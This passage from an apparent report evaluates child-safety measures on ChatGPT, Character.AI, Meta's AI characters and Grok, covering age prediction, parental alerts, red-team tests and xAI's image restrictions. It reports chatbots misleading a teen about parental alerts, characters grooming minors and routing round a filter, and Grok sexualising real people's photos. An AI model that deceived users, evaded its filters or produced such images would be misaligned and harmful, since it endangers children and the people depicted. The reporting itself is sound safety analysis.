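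The controls also blocked harmless schoolwork, including anatomy homework, historical texts that quoted slurs and basic advice on avoiding hackers. They did not notify parents of these refusals, so a parent might not know that a child couldn't get help with biology, just as they might not know about a dangerous conversation.

The Family Online Safety Institute ran a smaller test with a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reports gaps in age checks, delays before protections took effect, exposure to risky content and problems with purchases made inside the chat. The published summary helps identify faults, but it contains no rates, so readers can't use it to judge how common they are.

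Common Sense Media's rating of ChatGPT worsened during 2025. The group rated the chatbot a "moderate risk" for teenagers before the parental controls were introduced, then high risk on 23 October. On 14 November it rated ChatGPT's mental health support an unacceptable risk, the worst grade it gives. The group changed its tests over time, so the ratings don't prove that ChatGPT became more dangerous.

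### How many minors age prediction misses

In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats the figure and adds that around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the software could mistake about 12 million minors for adults. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

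The number of minors left without protection is probably below 12 million, because those who give their real age go straight into the teen version. If 60 million of the 100 million did so, and the software missed 12% of the rest, 4.8 million would be left in the adult version. But teenagers who lie about their age may be harder to detect, in which case the software would miss more than 12% of them. The press accounts don't specify which minors OpenAI tested.

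Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran a newer test in September 2026. Its researchers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and behaved like young teenagers for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even though it acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13.

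*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the system deliberately looks for several signals instead of trusting one statement, and can take up to two weeks to decide. The test ended halfway through that period, so the accounts might have switched later. OpenAI also has a good reason not to rely on one message, since an adult might write "I'm 13" in a story or a joke.

But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version. Delays like this are why Ofcom rejects behavioural estimates for enforcing a minimum age. OpenAI says users get some extra protection while they wait, though less than in the teen version. In January it promised to "default to a safer experience" when it was unsure of someone's age. The institute saw no sign of added safeguards on its accounts.

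A faster or stricter system would misclassify more adults. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If about 900 million were adults and the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, 45 million adults would be put in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were already stuck there and reluctant to send personal information to get out. Still, mistaking a teenager for an adult is more serious, because the teenager may lose protection during a crisis, while a misclassified adult loses some features until they verify their age.

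### The October 2026 test of parental alerts

The institute's assessment, published on 7 October, covered much more than age prediction. Researchers ran over 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. They used free and paid accounts with stated ages from 13 to 17, some of them linked to a parent's account, and mostly kept the default settings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates.

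To test the alerts, researchers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. They posed as teenagers in crisis and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

Two accounts that the researchers used for longer did produce alerts:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
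|---|---|---|
| Prompts on the account | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists said warranted a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | Three hours; three days | Both within an hour |

The system worked better than the figure of two alerts in 450 prompts suggests. OpenAI doesn't promise an alert for every message, and a parent who has just learned that their child is talking about suicide doesn't need one for each message that follows. The delay between the first disclosure and an alert is a better measure, and it was much shorter after the launch. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and neither was followed by another as the testers continued to discuss the same subjects.

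OpenAI objects that many of the new accounts weren't ready. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes a representative who said that linking can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. After linking, OpenAI aims to send alerts in under an hour. It told the institute that new accounts take about three hours to be ready, but added this to its help page only after the tests.

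The objection explains some of the missing alerts but not all of them. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. Even one account linked for more than three hours would show that the system can miss an explicit conversation, but calculating a failure rate would require the number in each group, which the institute doesn't give.

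The institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is, but its evidence is weak. It dates the post-launch suicide alert to 28 August, three days after the second round of tests began, so the account involved may have had little history unless testers had used it earlier. The eating disorder alert came on 11 September, the day after OpenAI turned that feature on.

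The researchers could settle much of the dispute by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the same conversations. If the alerts then arrived, the main fault would be a delay that OpenAI had not disclosed, and if they didn't, the problem would be in the detection.

A more sensitive system would catch more crises but send more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million linked teenagers are in crisis in a given week, and the system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Parents would receive 900 correct alerts and almost 5,000 false ones. Some correct alerts could also do harm, such as those sent to an abusive parent. OpenAI has reasons to be cautious about alerting parents, but an hour of explicit conversation about suicide gives it far more evidence than one ambiguous message.

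ChatGPT's replies added to the problem of missing alerts. It told a tester that it would not contact parents, although the account had alerts turned on. A teenager who believed this could reasonably feel deceived if their parents then received an alert. On another account, after a tester described symptoms of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT agreed to erase the disclosure from its memory. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* tells the models to take extra care with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

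### Crisis support before and after the launch

ChatGPT's answers to teenagers in crisis were often good. It generally did not give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused every request the institute made for sexual or romantic roleplay, before and after the launch. Its advice on friendship, puberty and family conflict was mostly suitable for teenagers.

The institute also checked whether replies referred users to crisis resources. Three psychiatrists had picked out 201 prompts that warranted such a referral, and the researchers entered these same prompts through accounts registered to 13-year-olds in both rounds.

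| Replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the user to a specific kind of health professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| did any of these three things | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the fourth row. It missed almost as many before the launch, and the change from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, which could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and less likely to be chance.

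Much of the fall came from a few subjects. The share of replies with a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drug and alcohol problems. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one. Adding a hotline to every answer would improve the scores in the table, but teenagers might learn to ignore it.

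The replies became about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. Before the launch, 28% of replies to the serious prompts ended with a question, usually one that checked whether the user was safe. Afterwards, only 2% did. These questions matter because the answer can reveal an emergency, such as a user who has already taken pills.

The comparison can't show that the teen mode caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI also changed it on 6 August, about two-thirds of the way through the first round. OpenAI's tests found that the new models gave shorter answers to many health questions, which may partly explain why replies included fewer hotlines and follow-up questions.

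Whether the model or the teen mode was responsible matters for judging the teen mode, though parents have little reason to care, because their children received both. If a model update can weaken crisis support within weeks, a successful test of a teen mode is good evidence only until the next update.

### Homework, breaks and friendship

The homework protections were easy to avoid. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can leave that mode by deleting a short tag from their message. The tutoring mode also often offered a button to show the answer. OpenAI told Fried that it intentionally lets teenagers leave the mode, following advice from education experts and teenagers. That is defensible for a study aid, but parents who set the hours might expect them to be binding.

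Outside the tutoring mode, ChatGPT usually showed a reminder when a tester asked it to do an assignment. It then completed all 80 assignments, whereas before the launch it had completed about 80% of them. Like TikTok's 60-minute prompt, the reminder is easy to ignore.

Quiet Hours were stronger because they shut the app, but a teenager could get around them by changing a setting on the device. OpenAI could fix this by enforcing the parent's schedule with its own clock.

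Break reminders rarely appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. The reminders apparently depend on the length of a single chat rather than the time spent on the app, so a teenager who often starts new chats may never see one. Instagram's Take a Break similarly missed frequent short visits.

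The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports almost no change in how ChatGPT handled friendship. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to it, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch. ChatGPT also described its favourite colour and interests, despite OpenAI's promise that it should not imply feelings. Teenagers can also make its style warmer and more enthusiastic.

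Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré that the new version doesn't behave very differently from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). His assessment fits the results on friendship and roleplay better than those on crisis support, where several measures worsened and a few improved.

### OpenAI's own under-18 tests

OpenAI published its first safety scores for under-18s twelve days before the launch. Each score is the share of replies that met OpenAI's rules for teenagers in difficult cases, many based on real conversations.

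| Subject | June 2026 model | August 2026 model (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |

OpenAI describes the August model's performance as strong but says that none of the differences is statistically significant. The score for eating disorders rose by 17 percentage points, which would normally be significant unless the test had about 50 examples or fewer. That is too few to establish whether the August model is better. The model still got almost one in five of the hard cases on eating disorders wrong.

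These scores are consistent with most of the institute's results. In both sets of tests, ChatGPT seldom gave teenagers sexual content or help with self-harm. But a reply can follow OpenAI's rules on harmful content without naming a hotline, which would explain how the model scored 98.7% on self-harm while the institute found many missed referrals. OpenAI's table also has no scores for alerts, age prediction or Quiet Hours.

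OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the test period. If this is the total number of displays, it could have risen because more teenagers used ChatGPT when school resumed, or because more of them were in distress. OpenAI could answer the criticism by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch. It could also publish how many teenagers have a linked parent and how quickly alerts reach those parents.

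### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over what the company told the public, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, a week after the institute published its assessment. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

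OpenAI's statements, like Meta's claim about Take a Break, could be accurate and still mislead parents. OpenAI's help page correctly describes Study Hours as setting how new chats start, and its announcement promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations". A parent who read carefully could have found these limits, but not the three-hour wait for alerts, because OpenAI had not yet published it.

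## Character.AI's teen safeguards and its ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, like OpenAI, tried to make open-ended chat safer for teenagers, but after about a year it removed the feature for under-18s in November 2025. While its earlier, partial safeguards were in place, campaigners using children's accounts recorded a harmful interaction about every five minutes. The ban blocked open-ended chat for minors the company identified as under 18, but within two weeks a television crew had got past it by giving a false age. Two months after the ban, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters.

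### Companion chatbots and the death of Sewell Setzer

A companion chatbot plays a character, such as a friend, a romantic partner or a figure from fiction, and keeps the user company. Some people use ChatGPT this way too, but companionship is Character.AI's main product. Its users invent the characters and publish them for others to talk to, so the company has no fixed script to check in advance.

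Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleged that a chatbot had cultivated an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship with him and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

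### A teen model and reports to parents

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI introduced changes meant to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued. In December 2024, days after a second lawsuit, the company announced a larger set of fixes, the main one being a separate model for teenagers. In a post that RetailWire quotes, the company said, without giving a figure, that this model would make teenagers less likely to receive sensitive or suggestive replies, even if they tried to prompt them.

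According to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, the company also began showing a link to a suicide helpline when a conversation touched on self-harm, and a reminder to all users after an hour of chatting. More prominent disclaimers told users that characters posing as doctors or psychologists were not real professionals.

In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email to parents that listed how much time their teenager spent on the app and which characters they talked to most, but not what anyone wrote. The teenager had to enter the parent's address to start the emails. This was a serious weakness, because a teenager who was hiding the app was unlikely to sign a parent up. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the parents in the first two lawsuits all said they hadn't known their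 children used the app.

### Tests while teenagers could still chat

ParentsTogether Action, an American campaign group, tested the app in 2025 with Heat Initiative, which also supported the two Instagram audits. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to characters through accounts registered to children. *Darling Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes. It classifies 296 as grooming and sexual exploitation and 173 as emotional manipulation and addiction. The rest involved violence, mental health risks or racism.

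The study counted interactions rather than conversations, so one long roleplay could add dozens to the total. The researchers also chose the characters and how long to continue each conversation, so the rate doesn't measure what an average teenager would see in an hour on the app. But the accounts had children's birthdays, so mistaken ages can't explain the failures. Characters wrote sexual messages to users the company classed as minors, months after it had introduced a model designed to prevent this.

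One recorded exchange suggests that a filter can block a message and still fail to protect a child. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test, cited in a court filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old and chatted with a character who said he was 21. When the app blocked one message in a sexual conversation, the character suggested switching to a private chat, although they were already in one, and continued the story.

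Common Sense Media rated Character.AI an unacceptable risk for teenagers. It was concerned about harmful content, but also that users could become confused about what was real and form attachments that interfered with human relationships. A filter is poorly suited to preventing unhealthy attachments, which can grow out of thousands of individually harmless messages.

### The ban and what replaced chat

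When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors on 29 October 2025, it said regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company also faced several lawsuits, and two US senators had announced a bill on chatbots and minors the day before.

Under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day at first. The company said it would lower the limit over the following weeks and end open-ended chat by 25 November, as Fortune reported. Teenagers could still read their old conversations and make videos and other content with the characters.

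The main replacement was Stories, which is interactive fiction. A teenager picks characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot develops. This removes much of the risk of a private relationship, since a user who selects from options can't easily confide in a character or steer it towards sex. AI still writes the story, though, so the text can be unsuitable.

### Who got past the ban

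Before the ban, users only had to enter a date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that they could easily enter a false one. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company then built its own age-estimation software and combined it with tools from Persona, which Roblox and OpenAI also use. One of the signals was the type of character a user chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. Like OpenAI's age prediction, such software has little data to work with when an account is new.

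The CBS programme *60 Minutes* tried the app in the week before its 7 December 2025 broadcast. Its team found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version, where open-ended chat was still available. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and carry on chatting. The test shows that the ban was easy to get round on a new account, but not whether the software would have caught the account later or how many teenagers did the same.

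The company's user numbers also don't show how many teenagers left after the ban. Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in January 2026, found from its records that users had created more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. Over 2.1 million of them, nearly 10%, had a stated age under 18, but the states think the company misclassified many other minors as adults. The states also cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026, about the same number as before the ban. If both monthly figures were current for their dates, the app did not lose the tenth of its users that SiliconANGLE had expected. Adults may have replaced the teenagers, or teenagers may have stayed for Stories or come back with adult birthdates.

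The last group matters most, because the ban could leave them worse off. Before the ban, a 15-year-old who gave a true age got the teen model. If the same teenager now opens an account as an adult to keep chatting, they get the adult model, which has weaker limits. Suppose the ban covers 2 million teenagers and 10% of them do this without being caught. Then 1.8 million lose open-ended chat and 200,000 move to the adult model. The ban would probably still reduce harm overall, unless those 200,000 included most of the teenagers who were already at risk. That is possible, because the most attached users have the strongest reason to return.

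Some later measures could help the teenagers whom the age checks miss, because protections that cover every user don't depend on a correct age. In 2026 the company announced stronger monitoring of conversations and better mental health resources for users who express suicidal thoughts, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

### What teenagers lost, and where they could go

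Some teenagers valued these conversations. Common Sense Media acknowledged that Character.AI might ease loneliness and offer something that feels like empathy without judgement, although it considered the evidence shaky. Other teenagers used the app mainly to write fiction, and Stories gives them less freedom than they had before. The ban on open-ended chat applies equally to a teenager inventing a detective plot and one who is in love with a chatbot.

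Suddenly cutting off access is a separate risk. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing the company, told the Associated Press that it had not addressed the possible psychological impact on young users who had become emotionally dependent. She raised this concern even though her clients wanted stronger protection. The company reduced chat time in steps, but the whole process took less than four weeks, which seems short for someone who has talked to the same character every evening for a year.

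The company was in a good position to study the effect. It knew how long each teenager had spent with each character, and it gave risk scores to users it flagged, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). It could have lowered the limit at different speeds for randomly assigned groups and offered each group the same follow-up survey. Without a comparison like this, nobody can tell whether four weeks was too fast.

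Teenagers who wanted to keep talking to a chatbot had alternatives. In a Pew Research Center survey that ended about three weeks before the announcement, 9% of American teenagers said they used Character.AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT and 20% for Meta AI. Many of those affected probably had another chatbot on their phone already. ChatGPT refuses romantic roleplay with known minors, but it may still give them harmful answers. Brinsa reports that in October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (formerly Digital Hate) put deliberately difficult questions to ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and judged 41% of the first answers harmful.

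Teenagers who lose open-ended chat on Character.AI may move to a smaller companion app, which could be worse because it may have no teen version. This is the best argument against a ban by one company, but it is hard to assess because there is little public evidence on where the teenagers went. It is also weaker because teenagers who switch apps lose the character they were attached to and their history with it, and some will not start again.

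Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, probably not because of the ban. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But it spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. Its bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that protecting minors bankrupts a chatbot company.

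### Meta's AI characters

Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, some made by the company and others by users. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

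This failure differed from Character.AI's. A model that breaks a rule against romance with children needs better training or filtering, but Meta's written rules permitted the behaviour, so a chatbot could flirt with a 13-year-old while following them.

Two weeks later Meta said it was retraining its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and that it would limit teenagers to a selection of characters for the time being. In October it promised controls that would let parents turn off private chats with characters. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its characters until it had built a new version. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software classified as teenagers. Everyone affected kept access to Meta's general AI assistant.

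The next month, New Mexico's trial of Meta brought out results from the company's own attempts to provoke bad answers from one of its products. Axios reported that the results were in a document from June 2025, two months before the Reuters story. The product failed 66.8% of tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm. Meta replied that these results were why it had never launched the product.

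If that is right, the testing worked as intended, and the percentages are not direct evidence about the characters teenagers were using, because they come from prompts designed to cause failures. The document is still evidence that Meta could measure these risks by mid-2025. Meta has not published equivalent figures for the characters it did release, either before or after the retraining. Those figures would show whether the partial fix had worked before the company gave up on it.

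Meta could remove its AI characters for teenagers more easily than Character.AI could remove open-ended chat. The characters were a small addition to apps that teenagers open for other reasons, whereas open-ended chat was the main thing Character.AI offered them.

### California's law and the sale of the company

California turned some of the voluntary fixes into duties. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, was signed on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its requirements are no stricter than what Character.AI was already doing:

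| | Character.AI's own measures | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | After an hour, for all users | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Link to a helpline | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services |
| Sexual content | Separate model for teenagers, then no open-ended chat | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against urging minors to engage in sexual conduct |
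| Open-ended chat for minors | Removed | Allowed |
| Age checks | Software and Persona | Not required |

The law's advantage is that companies can't drop these measures when they become inconvenient. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That is more than most publish now, but the count won't show whether the chatbot missed other users who needed a referral.

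SB 243's duties towards minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. This gives companies a reason not to check ages too closely, and it leaves out a 14-year-old who has given an adult birthday. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He was concerned that the bill could amount to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots. Character.AI announced its own ban on open-ended chat for minors 16 days later.

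SB 243 doesn't require Character.AI to ban open-ended chat for minors, so a new owner could reverse the ban without breaking the law. Bot Mutiny reports that the states raised this in the bankruptcy court in October 2026. They also objected that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors and doesn't extend to Stories. They want any buyer to restrict minors' open-ended chats and to use age checks that rely on more than a stated birthday.

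On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the platform's buyer, with a bid of more than $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer is committed to its safety standards and will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale of users' private chats. Excluding minors answers part of their objection, but it depends on the same age records as the ban. If a 14-year-old passed as an adult, their conversations will go to the buyer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

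## Grok's limits on sexualised images of real people

In January 2026, xAI restricted its chatbot, Grok, after users of the social network X had spent two weeks asking it to sexualise photos of real women and children. Grok had posted millions of sexualised images in that time. Unlike Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, which fails whenever the company mistakes a teenager for an adult, xAI's restrictions did not depend on users' ages, because the company controlled the image tool and could change what it produced for everyone at once. The surge subsided after the restrictions, but they did not at first cover Grok's own app and website. In February and March, about 3% of the public conversations in which Grok made an image still produced a sexualised picture of a real person.

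### One request, posted in public

Grok has an account on X that replies to users in public. In December 2025 xAI let it edit images, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photo with a request and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that making and spreading such an image had previously taken several steps on different services.

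Requests surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, the owner of X and xAI, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

xAI said little at first. The press quoted an apology from Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) explains that the chatbot had written it at a user's request. Grok's account also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. That is weak evidence of the company's position too, since the chatbot writes posts for that account. An X spokesperson told TechSpot that people who prompted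 Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although X could also have switched the function off.

### How many images

Three groups estimated the scale by sampling Grok's public posts. The first was AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Conger and colleagues at The New York Times published their estimate on 22 January, the same day the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

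| | Images examined | Share sexualised | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, published 5 January | More than 20,000 | 53% (people in minimal clothing) | None given |
| Conger and colleagues, 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 29 December–8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% (men, women and children) | 3 million in 11 days |

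The estimates differ partly because the groups counted different things. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center included anyone in underwear or swimwear. It also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so its 3 million is not a count of victims. Even the lower estimate is 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak.

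The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and from that estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. AI Forensics found only 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing in a sample of similar size, mostly from an earlier period. Even that lower rate would imply thousands of images over the Center's 11 days.

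### What xAI restricted and what it left open

xAI and X introduced three restrictions within a week:

| Date | Restriction | Who it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users could make or edit images through Grok's account on X | Non-paying users of X | Paying users, the separate app and the website |
| 14 January | No edits showing real people in revealing clothing | Everyone using Grok's account on X | The app and the website |
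| 14 January | No images of real people in revealing clothing where they are illegal | Users in those countries | Users elsewhere |

The first restriction limited who could make the images but did not forbid them. Conger and colleagues report that it significantly reduced the number of images, and requiring a subscription may deter casual abusers and make the rest easier to identify. But a subscriber could still have Grok undress a stranger, and Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the app still made pictures for people who paid nothing. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse imagery, had already said that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

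The second restriction was much stronger. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that it applied to paying and non-paying users in every country. Afterwards Grok largely ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, though it still made some images of them in other close-fitting clothes. More than a week later, Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

The second restriction covered everyone who used Grok's account on X, without requiring parents to link accounts or users to find a setting, whereas Take a Break had reached 1.8% of Instagram's teenagers. Parental controls and optional settings could not have solved this problem, because the person harmed is usually not the person using the feature. A teenage girl with the strictest settings on her account, or with no account at all, can't stop someone else from uploading her photo. The protection had to be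 in the image tool, so its success depended on which routes to the tool xAI covered and how reliably the filter recognised a sexualising edit.

### What the re-tests found

After X announced the new limits, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves to Grok and asked it to undress them or put them in provocative poses (Reuters, *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%, according to dev.ua. In 31 cases the reporters had warned that the person in the photo was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to humiliate the person.

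In a second round, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67%. With so few requests, the drop from the first round could be due to chance. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* adds that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so blocking such requests was technically possible.

These tests mainly covered private chats, which the 14 January limit on Grok's X account did not apply to. They show how much xAI had left unrestricted, but not how well the restriction worked on X.

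Fontana and colleagues provide better evidence on the public account. They asked X for research access to its data in late 2025, and X refused. They then used ten of their own accounts to sample Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and received one. A researcher checked each by hand and confirmed 1,526.

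That is 3.05% of the conversations with images, or 2.94% excluding 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the photo. The daily rate was mostly in the low single digits, though it reached just over 6% on one day. The missing pictures make these figures somewhat uncertain, because X may have deleted some of them for breaking its rules. If all the missing pictures had been abusive, the overall rate would be 5.8%.

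The researchers looked only at conversations in which Grok made an image, which leaves out the requests it refused, so the 3% doesn't measure how often abusive requests succeeded. The 1,526 successful requests would be 10% of the total if users had made 15,260 abusive requests, but 76% if they had made 2,000.

The 3% is also hard to compare with the 41–65% found in early January, because the January samples counted sexualised images, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted conversations with a clear request to sexualise a real person. They have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about a trend. Still, the gap is so large that the share on X almost certainly fell. The restrictions probably caused much of the fall, since the number of images dropped when the first restriction took effect, but some users would have lost interest in the craze anyway.

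A small group of users was responsible for much of the remaining abuse. Fontana and colleagues traced the confirmed cases to 839 users. The 170 users with more than one case accounted for 56% of the total, and nine users accounted for a fifth. X could have substantially reduced the number of cases by suspending a few accounts. Those users would have had to pay again to return, because making images through Grok on X now required a subscription.

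The other cases are harder to stop. Many of the requests would look harmless to a filter that checked only the text, because the harm came from applying them to a particular person's photo. Instagram's bullying filters failed for a similar reason. Turning off image generation on X altogether would have worked, but in this sample it would also have stopped about 32 other image conversations for each confirmed case of abuse. A ban on editing photos of real people would have stopped fewer of those conversations, but it would still need software that can recognise a real person.

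In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which also reports that guides to avoiding the restrictions were circulating publicly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. WIRED's search can't measure how common such images are, but it found these almost five months after X had declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

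### Grok's protections for teenagers

Common Sense Media (2026) used accounts representing teenagers to test Grok's app, website and X account, and published its assessment on 27 January. It found that Grok did not effectively identify users under 18, so they could easily reach the adult version, including companion characters designed for erotic roleplay. Even with Kids Mode on, Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas.

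The group's announcement gives no failure rates. One of the group's funders, OpenAI, competes with xAI, though the group has also rated ChatGPT harshly. The findings suggest that xAI's teen protections had two weaknesses that the image restriction on X did not: they depended on knowing a user's age, and Kids Mode did nothing unless someone turned it on. The group's Robbie Torney also criticised xAI for putting image-making "behind a paywall rather than removing it".

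### How far the fixes followed regulators

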